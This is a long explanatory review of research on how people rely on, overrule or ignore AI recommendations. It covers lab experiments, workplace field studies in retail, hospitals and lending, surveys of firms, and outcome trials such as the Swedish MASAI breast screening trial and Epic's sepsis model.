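In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while being shown the AI's probability. When that probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been more accurate by copying the AI. When it was 0.5, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a policy that lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaves the rest to people. They tested this policy against alternatives on 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages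 over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

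Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave better results than leaving them all to either one. Helping people with their share improved results by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People were given the cases on which the AI was close to undecided, so they learned little from its probability. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability improved results by more than 3 points.

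People did poorly on cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's information properly would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but this reduced accuracy only modestly.

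An earlier study, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. A bank would therefore need to find out which mistake its officers make before training them to correct it.

The AI in the fact-checking experiment gave a number without reasons, so the result does not show that explanations are useless. Selective automation also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. A biased model may have high confidence scores for exactly the people it misjudges, and under this policy no officer would see their files. The bank would have to review a random sample of the automated decisions to find the pattern.

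### Answers that are cheap to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments used the wrong kind. Highlighted words show what influenced a model, but someone who wants to know whether a review is positive still has to read the rest of it. The highlights may even lead people to stop reading before a negative ending. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out.

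Suppose a language model gives an applicant's income as €48,000 a year and quotes the payslip line that shows it. If finding the figure takes an officer five minutes and checking the quoted line takes ten seconds, the officer can find 12 figures in an hour or check 360. The explanation does not need to be faithful to how the model arrived at the figure, because the officer can check the figure against the payslip.

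The argument is weaker for forecasts. An officer can verify a customer's income and debt, but not the model's prediction that the customer will repay, because nothing in the file can prove it. The argument applies better to fact-checking. If the AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had quoted the relevant Wikipedia passage, participants could have settled many of the uncertain statements quickly, and assistance might have added more than 0.2 points.

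People can also learn how far to trust an AI's explanations by finding out afterwards whether its answers were right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that most gave participants no such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), but this average rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero.

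None of the studies directly compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. The human-AI pairs in their experiment did better than either the people or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a customer repaid, and never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. A bank could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, though these include only people it approved.

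### Paid participants and experts at work

It is unclear whether short experiments exaggerate or understate overreliance on AI at work. The review readers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment worked for 13 minutes and earned $3.35 on average. They had no customers to face, and only 50 reviews from which to learn how the AI behaved. Experts know more and face greater consequences for mistakes, which should make them more careful. But they may also have a backlog of files, and years of correct advice can make anyone less vigilant.

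The AI also makes mistakes unusually often in these experiments. It was wrong about 8 of the 50 beer reviews, so participants encountered an error every few minutes. If a bank's model were wrong about one application in 200 and an officer read 20 a day, the officer would encounter an error about once every two working weeks and would have to notice it among 199 correct recommendations.

Experiments with professionals are closer to real work, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study read descriptions of patients, and Lee and colleagues took their cases from a teaching collection, which tends to favour difficult cases. The explanations may be artificial too. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, an experiment with radiology reports, used explanations made for the study and cautions that those from systems such as ChatGPT may affect people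 differently.

Experts also have to answer to people who know what the AI recommended. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist and the AI agreed, 63 per cent chose to follow the radiologist's recommendation. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, only 48 per cent did, and participants rated the radiologist lower. They did not penalise a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI.

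Real patients might react differently, especially if the radiologist explained the disagreement. But a radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to order a test she believes is unnecessary, even if she has correctly spotted the AI's mistake. In most laboratory experiments, someone who rejects the AI's advice risks losing at most a small bonus.

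## Field studies and surveys of organisations

When employees reject good advice, a shop can run out of stock or a cancer can go undetected. Field researchers study such decisions in the workplace, usually with less control than they would have in a laboratory. The findings of two field studies seem to conflict. Employees of a fashion company followed an opaque model more readily than one they could understand, whereas doctors in two of three departments at an American hospital made little real use of opaque AI tools.

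### Stock for the shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product a fashion company sends to each shop. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's article for MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. A shop that gets too few handbags runs out and loses sales, while one that gets too many is left with stock that another shop could have sold.

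For half of the decisions, the allocators saw recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for last week, 0.3 for the week before and 0.2 for the week before that, and a shop sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6

The model would recommend about 8 handbags. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The allocators could not easily follow how it reached a number.

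They accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and performed better with it. This was not because the interpretable model gave worse advice. Brown reports that where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues looked for the reason in 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They found what they call "overconfident troubleshooting", where people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimate their own understanding of complex processes. With the opaque model, allocators couldn't see any reasoning steps to dispute. With the interpretable model, an allocator who had planned to send 5 handbags might see that last week's 10 sales had raised the recommendation to 8. She decides that rain drove shoppers indoors that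 week, sends 5, and the shop runs out. She could be right about the rain, but on average the allocators' overrides reduced the company's sales.

The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. When people are uncertain, they often follow others who know the work. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm", and think that this and the allocators' inability to question the model both raised acceptance.

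The two models in the experiment differed in more than readability. The opaque model also used more information and had colleagues' backing. An allocator with a holiday sale coming up has good reason to distrust a formula that uses only the last three weeks of data. To isolate the effect of interpretability, a company would have to give everyone the same model and show its workings to only some of them. The study still casts doubt on the common assumption that employees will follow a model more closely if they understand it.

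In the flat-price experiments, people who could see the formula corrected an obvious mistake less than others did, while the allocators corrected too much. In both cases, seeing how the model worked did not help people recognise when it was wrong.

Explanations may also make employees too confident in a prediction. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in which only some counsellors saw SHAP values for an algorithm's assessments. The researchers expected counsellors to feel surer of a prediction when the explanation matched their own beliefs about causes, and they report evidence of this. A loan officer who already thinks frequent house moves are a bad sign would then be most reassured by explanations that mention house moves, even if the prediction was no more reliable.

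### Three hospital departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent ten months observing more than 1,000 diagnoses, made with and without AI, and conducted 33 interviews. Each of the three departments used a neural network that had done well in published tests but did not explain its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and in most cases the two differed.

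| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI's output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Doubt before seeing it | High | High | Lower |
| What radiologists did with it | Investigated it and often changed their minds | Mostly ignored it | Ignored it or accepted it without much thought |

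Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly combined the AI's results with their own. They had to find nodules, small white spots that are easily confused with blood vessels or bone. When the AI circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. They also adjusted the contrast and checked whether the spot had appeared on earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the patient's scan and never learned why the AI had circled the spot.

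In one case, the AI marked three places that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist found that two marks showed only bits of bone, and became more confident in the original opinion as a result. When a technical fault kept the AI's results from loading, a third radiologist contacted the technician and put the case aside, then reluctantly finished it without the results.

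The breast cancer radiologists usually glanced at the places the AI had marked and dismissed them as false alarms. One complained that the AI had marked some specks of calcium but not others that looked identical to her. They also disregarded the AI when it failed to mark something that worried them. In one such case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images, and a colleague who read them judged the area benign. The AI may have been right not to mark it, but Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell, because they had no long-term record of the patient's health. For the same reason, they do not know whether the department's patients would have been better off if the radiologists had followed the AI more often.

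Estimating a child's bone age seemed better suited to AI. Radiologists compare an X-ray of the hand with standard pictures in a textbook, one for each year of age, and then judge whether the child's development is within the normal range. The hospital's radiologists had been keen to try the tool, which agreed with radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95 per cent of published test cases. But in about two thirds of the cases at the hospital, its estimate of the age differed from theirs. Both results can be true because estimates of 11 and 12 for the same child may both fall within the normal range. The differences made the radiologists doubt themselves as well as the AI. They guessed which bones it was using but had no way to find out.

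### Why opacity had different effects

All three hospital tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one department used its tool and the others largely didn't. Unlike DeStefano and colleagues, Lebovitz and colleagues did not compare opaque tools with interpretable ones, so their study is better evidence about what helps people use an opaque tool well than about whether they would have preferred an interpretable one.

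The form of the output probably mattered, because some outputs are easier to investigate than others. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and she can examine the slices herself. In the breast department, the hardest question was whether an abnormal area was cancer. The AI answered by marking the area, but gave no information that could settle a disagreement. A bone age is even harder to investigate, because it is a single number for the whole hand. The allocators also got a single number, which they could follow or overrule, but nobody could check it until the sales came in.

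Breast radiologists also had very little time, as each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Properly examining four AI marks at 20 seconds each would take nearly half of that time. Lung radiologists were busy too, but thought the extra work was worthwhile because the AI sometimes found a nodule they had missed. The breast radiologists had concluded from years of false alarms that it was not. Both opinions can sustain themselves, since a radiologist who dismisses every mark at a glance will seldom discover that one was right.

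DeStefano and colleagues limit their conclusion to situations where employees feel very uncertain. This fits the lung radiologists, who welcomed a second opinion, and the bone age radiologists, who had felt little need for one. But the breast radiologists were highly uncertain and ignored the AI anyway. Uncertainty may make people want help, but they also need some reason to think the help is good before they use it.

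The allocators had such a reason, because their colleagues had tested the model. The hospital had bought its breast and lung tools as additions to a supplier's imaging software. Colleagues can also discourage acceptance. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal Management Science, summarises a field study of ride-sharing drivers by Liu and colleagues (2023). An algorithm recommended where the drivers should go to find passengers. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of a place or what other drivers were doing.

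These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and two studies with four groups of employees cannot establish which of them matters most. An experiment with a pharmaceutical company's sales force offers more direct evidence that working conditions matter. Krakowski and colleagues (2025) varied procedures, training, incentives and who had authority to decide, and tried to match these to how each salesperson preferred to think. Salespeople did better with AI when the arrangement suited them, but could do worse than before when it did not. In their introduction, the researchers attribute the bad results partly to confusion over roles and to salespeople not using the AI.

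### Blocking managers' discounts

Software at Zalando, a large European clothing retailer, gives each product a discount of between 0 and 70 per cent in each country, and category managers can override it with a larger one. Zalando measured the value of these overrides by secretly blocking some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two experiments on the overrides in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando.

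A manager who specialises in outdoor clothing may notice that a style is going out of fashion before the software can detect it in the sales figures. But managers can be overconfident, and interviews confirmed that some distrusted the software because they could not see how it worked. Managers also gave a product the same discount everywhere. If a coat sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy, a 40 per cent discount in both countries may clear the Italian stock but reduce profit in Sweden. The software can set a different price in each country.

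For the first experiment, Huelden and colleagues ranked the managers' discounts by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's forecasts predicted at the manager's price and at the software's price. They used only the lower-ranked half, which covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of these discounts for 15 days. They assigned similar products to the same group because a shopper who found one pair of boots too expensive might otherwise have bought a similar pair from the comparison group, which would have exaggerated the effect.

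They calculated the effect as

effect = change in the blocked group − change in the other group

If the average profit per product rises from €10 to €16 in the blocked group and falls from €10 to €8 in the other, the effect is 6 − (−2), or €8. Subtracting the other group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a spell of warm weather. Without the blocking, we would expect the blocked group to earn €8 per product, so its actual profit of €16 is 100 per cent higher.

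The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked managers' discounts regardless of their predicted quality. The table gives the results for products that managers had chosen to discount.

| Effect of blocking the discounts | Lower-ranked half (first experiment) | All discounts (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | about +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
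| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

Profit can rise when sales fall because a discount comes entirely out of the margin. A jacket that costs the shop €60 earns €40 at a price of €100 but only €10 at €70, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same. The 237 per cent increase applies to the discounts that looked worst in advance, not to Zalando's total profit. Products with large discounts may earn very little to begin with, so even a small gain could be a large percentage increase.

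The average result of the second experiment did not show the difference between good and bad overrides. Blocking the higher-ranked half of the managers' discounts reduced profit, while blocking the lower-ranked half seemed to increase it, although the increase could have been chance. Huelden and colleagues think the good overrides worked because Zalando limits how far the software can change a price each week. A manager who knows that demand has collapsed can exceed that limit.

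They recommend letting managers override the software but blocking the overrides that are poor according to the forecasts. The forecasts did not include everything the managers knew, but they still helped separate good overrides from bad ones. This required no explanation of the software or of the managers' reasoning. However, two weeks may be too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes. If Zalando later had to sell them at an even larger discount, some of the extra profit would disappear.

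### When overriding helps

Employees who always follow a model add nothing to its accuracy. Those who sometimes overrule it change the number of right decisions by

wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations overturned

If loan officers overrule a model on 50 of 1,000 applications and are right about 30 of them, the bank makes 10 more correct decisions. If they are right about only 20, it makes 10 fewer.

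Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on real loan evaluations. They tested four arrangements that differed in how much information the decision required and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four, so showing the rationale was not essential. Evaluators added much more value when they used inconsistencies as a sign that the algorithm might be wrong. These results are more encouraging for lenders than the laboratory research, in which people working with AI usually did worse on such choices than the better of the two did alone.

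People can also correct a model's inputs without changing its calculation. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) tested this at an American car parts chain. Letting managers adjust the forecasts that an algorithm used to set stock levels raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average. Their judgement helped most with high-margin parts, parts from large suppliers and parts with a short sales history. The last result makes sense because an algorithm has little data on a new part, while a manager may know which cars it fits.

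The same experiment showed that a company should not judge such adjustments by forecast accuracy alone. Ordering 12 of a part when customers want 10 is as large an error as ordering 8, but the consequences differ. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* notes that ordering more than a system recommends risks spoilage and storage costs, while ordering less risks empty shelves. For a profitable part that keeps for years, ordering too many may cost less than ordering too few.

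Employees often fail to adjust their overrides to how much they know. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight every time. Suppose it predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, a manager predicts 140, and she always takes the midpoint of 120. She should stay close to 140 if she has heard about a festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, but probably close to 100 if she only has a hunch. In their experiments, people made this mistake less often when they knew which inputs the algorithm used. A list of inputs is much easier to provide than an explanation of how a neural network combines them. It might also have helped the allocators by directing their attention to information the model lacked.

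Managers may keep hiring decisions for themselves because they overestimate how well they make them. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies and colleagues, 2024) studied this in an online experiment with 754 managers. According to the special issue's introduction, telling managers how well they had done at hiring increased the share who delegated the decision to an algorithm from 34 to 50 per cent. Making the algorithm transparent had surprisingly little effect. This was not a field study, but a company could give its recruiters the same feedback, at least about the people they hired.

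A person may be useful without improving the decision. In a field experiment on financial advice, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that customers were more likely to follow an AI's advice when a human adviser was involved, especially on riskier investments. The adviser did not change the quality of the advice. Customers benefited because the advice was good and more of them followed it, but the same trust in bad advice would have cost them money.

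### What firms report about themselves

Field studies follow one company or hospital at a time, whereas surveys can show how common a problem is. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, collected answers from 118 firms. Asked about the AI technologies they used, 46 per cent said they had only a "partial understanding" and 34 per cent a "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the gap largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. Some of this opacity may therefore come from suppliers' secrecy rather than the models' complexity.

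Firms can interpret "complete" and "partial" understanding differently. A bank might claim complete understanding because its engineers can read the code, because it has tested the model thoroughly, or because it gets SHAP values with every decision. Another bank with the same model might more cautiously answer "partial". The answer also depends on who fills in the form, since an engineer and a compliance officer may understand the same system very differently.

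The consultancy McKinsey reported in *Building AI trust* (2024) that 40 per cent of respondents to its survey considered explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce it. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in such gaps. A company that uses a chatbot to draft emails may recognise the risk in general but have little reason to spend money on it, so the gap does not necessarily show negligence.

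Neither survey can show whether firms that understand their AI make better decisions. Tapestry's allocators believed they understood the simple model, and would presumably have said so in a survey. To find out whether understanding helps, a regulator would need to know how often each bank's officers overrule its model and how often customers repay the resulting loans.

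## Trials that judge an opaque system by its results

Some defenders of opaque AI think hospitals should judge a diagnostic model the way doctors have judged some drugs, by testing whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients who took the drug got better.

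### Why results can matter more than reasons

An explanation is worth more in a field that people understand well. Structural engineers know which loads and materials matter to a bridge, so their reasons for a design are good evidence that the bridge will stand. Medical theories are much less reliable. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each usually has a plausible theory behind it. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

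Doctors may also draw on associations they cannot put into words, for example when deciding how far a trial's result applies to an older patient with two other diseases. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses for little benefit. The danger in the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk came from using it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

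Under this argument, a hospital would use an opaque model only for the tasks on which trials had compared it with the alternatives, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A model needs retesting more often than a drug such as aspirin, because its supplier can change it overnight. Critics add that a slightly less accurate model might do patients more good if doctors understood it and used it better. A trial can address that objection only if it measures patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

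In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) applies similar reasoning beyond medicine. He argues that people can judge whether to trust a model without seeing inside it, provided they can run it on any case they like. Seeing inside a complex model is usually not enough anyway, which is why programmers test software even when they can read all the code. Shen's conclusion follows partly from his definition of trust as a judgement about how well a model will do a specified task on a specified kind of data, which running the model can measure. He accepts that reading a model can help when the task is vague or data are scarce. Many people also lack the access he has in mind. A customer refused a loan, for example, usually sees only one result from the lending model, even though the bank's engineers may be able to run it a million times.

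### Reasons a doctor can learn from

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that a hospital can check whether a model is reliable and fair without knowing how it works. Their concern is that doctors need reasons in order to revise and improve their own judgement.

In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and finds that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes the treatment and knows to consider the risk in later patients. An equally accurate black box could have led to the same treatment, but the doctor would not have learned about the risk from it.

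The black box would also force her either to keep to her own plan, knowing it is probably the worse treatment, or to act against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think this can weaken her integrity, and that she cannot fully account for a decision when her only reason is that an accurate model recommended it.

They also hope that transparent models will lead to discoveries. One such model linked cardiac arrest patients' creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to how they did after a particular treatment. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing whom to treat. That is a good use of a transparent model, though only a trial could establish that patients do better when doctors use the score.

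Lim and colleagues do not claim that these benefits always outweigh greater accuracy, and they give them less weight in emergencies, when doctors have no time to reflect. They also count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches what the model does, and leave open whether the best models can have such explanations. The technical tests of SHAP and similar methods give reason to doubt that they can. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations that exposed a model's bias did not protect clinicians from it any better. Lim and colleagues reply that better design and training could help. A hospital could test how transparency affects doctors' own skill by giving some doctors a transparent model and others a black box for a year, then comparing how well both groups diagnosed patients without any AI.

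### How the MASAI trial worked

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what it takes to judge an opaque system by its results. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists used a commercial system called Transpara, which consists of convolutional neural networks, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Its complexity and secret code make it opaque.

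Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to randomly assign 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The computer assigned each woman after staff had taken her images, and neither she nor those staff knew her group. The radiologists did know, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

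Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also influenced what the radiologists noticed, because they could see the score from the start and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks around suspicious places after their own reading. The researchers wanted the scores to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms about low-risk images and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

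At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and only radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. Two of them met to decide difficult cases. Under the trial's instructions, they were to recall every woman in the highest-scoring group, about 1 per cent of the total, unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. They recalled only 39 per cent of these women, and were therefore far from simply approving the AI's results, even in this group. The AI had more influence over the outcome for women it scored from 1 to 9, because only one radiologist read their mammograms and there was no second reader to catch a missed cancer.

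### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, while others grew quickly after the screening. The table combines both papers' results with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

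| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was also higher:

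with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent above the rate with standard screening. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening narrowly passed this test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the result if it refers to the 82 and 93.

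It is also unclear how much the women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment had made the two groups so similar, roughly 65 women in the standard group probably had cancers that were still undetected after two years. Some of those cancers would be found at the next screening, and earlier treatment might have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

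Hernström and colleagues found, reassuringly, that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that AI-supported screening did not find more of the low-grade, non-invasive growths least likely to become dangerous. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Neither paper measures whether fewer women died.

The trial gives limited support to the idea that people can improve without being given reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and that the difference was larger in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned how far to trust the AI from the test results of women they recalled. That would be learning from outcomes, but the larger difference could also be due to chance.

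MASAI tested the scores, the marks, the instructions and the radiologists together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. No group used an interpretable system, so one might have done as well. The trial does show that a screening programme can measure an opaque system's effect on patients without knowing how it works. The results also include cases where the software failed. It could not analyse 342 mammograms, so two radiologists read them as usual, and the researchers still counted those women in the AI group.

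### A sepsis model that did poorly elsewhere

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and every hour's delay in treating it is associated with higher mortality. The American company Epic built a model into its patient-record software to warn staff which patients were at risk. Hospitals used the model widely, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that independent evaluations found it performed poorly.

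*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in these outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest is slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers obtained these figures by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients at other hospitals.

The first version was a penalised regression, not deep learning. A penalised regression is a weighted sum whose weights are kept small during training, and this one used the same weights at every hospital. Such a formula can be quite readable, but the model was proprietary, so it was opaque to hospitals mainly because the formula was secret. Publishing the weights might have exposed a suspicious input. For example, a model that counted antibiotics as a warning sign might mostly flag patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. But nobody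 could have worked out an AUC of 0.47 from the weights alone. *Transforming sepsis management* explains that a model's performance also depends on a hospital's patients, practices and data quality.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees, making it harder to interpret, and learns from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These results are much better than the first version's, but the model still produced many false alarms and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

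A good AUC and a flood of false alarms are compatible because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model warns about 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of the others. That makes 32 correct warnings and 144 false ones, so

share of warnings that are correct = 32 / (32 + 144) = 18%

Nurses who find that four out of five warnings are false may start to ignore them all. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would miss this risk. Scoring the model on the highest warning each patient received at any time could also mislead the hospital, because that warning might have come after doctors had started treatment.

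### Image models that learn the hospital

A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has no medical connection to it. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 400 of the patients have the disease, and 1,000 from hospital B, where only 20 do. Each hospital stamps its own marking on the images. The network could rate everyone from A as higher-risk than everyone from B using only the marking.

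On new X-rays from the same two hospitals, this network would seem to have learned something. About 95.2 per cent of patients with pneumonia come from A, and 62.0 per cent of patients without it come from B. In a random pair of one patient with the disease and one without, the network therefore ranks them correctly 59 per cent of the time. In another 39 per cent of pairs both patients come from the same hospital, and these ties count half:

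AUC = 0.952 × 0.620 + ½ × 0.391 = 0.79

The network would score 0.5 if tested on either hospital alone, because every patient there has the same marking. It would also score 0.5 at a third hospital with its own marking.

Shen describes a common mistake with early deep learning models in medicine, which was to test a model on data from one hospital and conclude that it would work at another. The remedy is to test the model at the other hospital, which doesn't require knowing how it works. If the model fails there, explanations can help to find the cause. For example, a saliency map might have marked the word "portable" in the X-rays that Rudin mentions, and somebody could then have covered up the word and retrained the network. Shen also describes an image model that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. An analysis of which features influenced its output revealed this and suggested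 which pictures it would get wrong.

Inspection works less well when people cannot see the shortcut. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which AI models could tell patients' race from X-rays and other medical images, even after the researchers had allowed for obvious clues such as body build. Trained professionals could not do this, so a doctor looking at a saliency map would have had nothing to recognise. Comparing error rates between groups could still reveal whether a diagnostic model treated them differently, if the hospital had recorded each patient's group. This comparison was not possible in MASAI, which had no data on race or ethnicity.

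### What outcome testing requires

An organisation first needs a result it can observe. In breast screening, pathologists examine tissue to confirm a cancer, and the Swedish cancer registry records later diagnoses. Sepsis is less clear-cut because doctors have used several definitions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. To find out whether refused customers would have repaid, a bank could approve a small random sample of the applications its model rejects, if it is willing to lose money on some of them.

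It also needs enough cases, and rare outcomes require very large trials. The margin of error for MASAI's interval cancers depends mainly on how many such cancers there were, not on how many women took part. To get the limits, one divides and multiplies the ratio of the two rates, 0.88, by

e^(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 1.35

This gives a range of 0.65 to 1.18. With a tenth as many women and cancers, the range would have been about 0.34 to 2.2, so the trial could not have ruled out that AI doubled the rate. MASAI was still too small to answer some questions. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, and those without it found 40. The difference may be due to a weakness of the AI or to chance.

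Hill's fear that opaque systems will make strange and dangerous errors is harder to address with trials. An error that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 41 per cent chance of appearing at all among the 53,043 women in the AI group, and someone would then have to notice it. Limiting what the system may do by itself protects against such errors better than a larger trial would.

A good result applies only to people and conditions like those in the test. MASAI took place in one region of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists had years of experience. Transpara's supplier had calibrated it so that about 10 per cent of mammograms would get the top score, but in the trial only 7.2 per cent did. This caused no obvious harm, but a hospital that used the supplier's figure to plan staffing would have overestimated how many images needed a second reader.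 A lender faces larger shifts, since a model tested while jobs were plentiful may fail in a recession.

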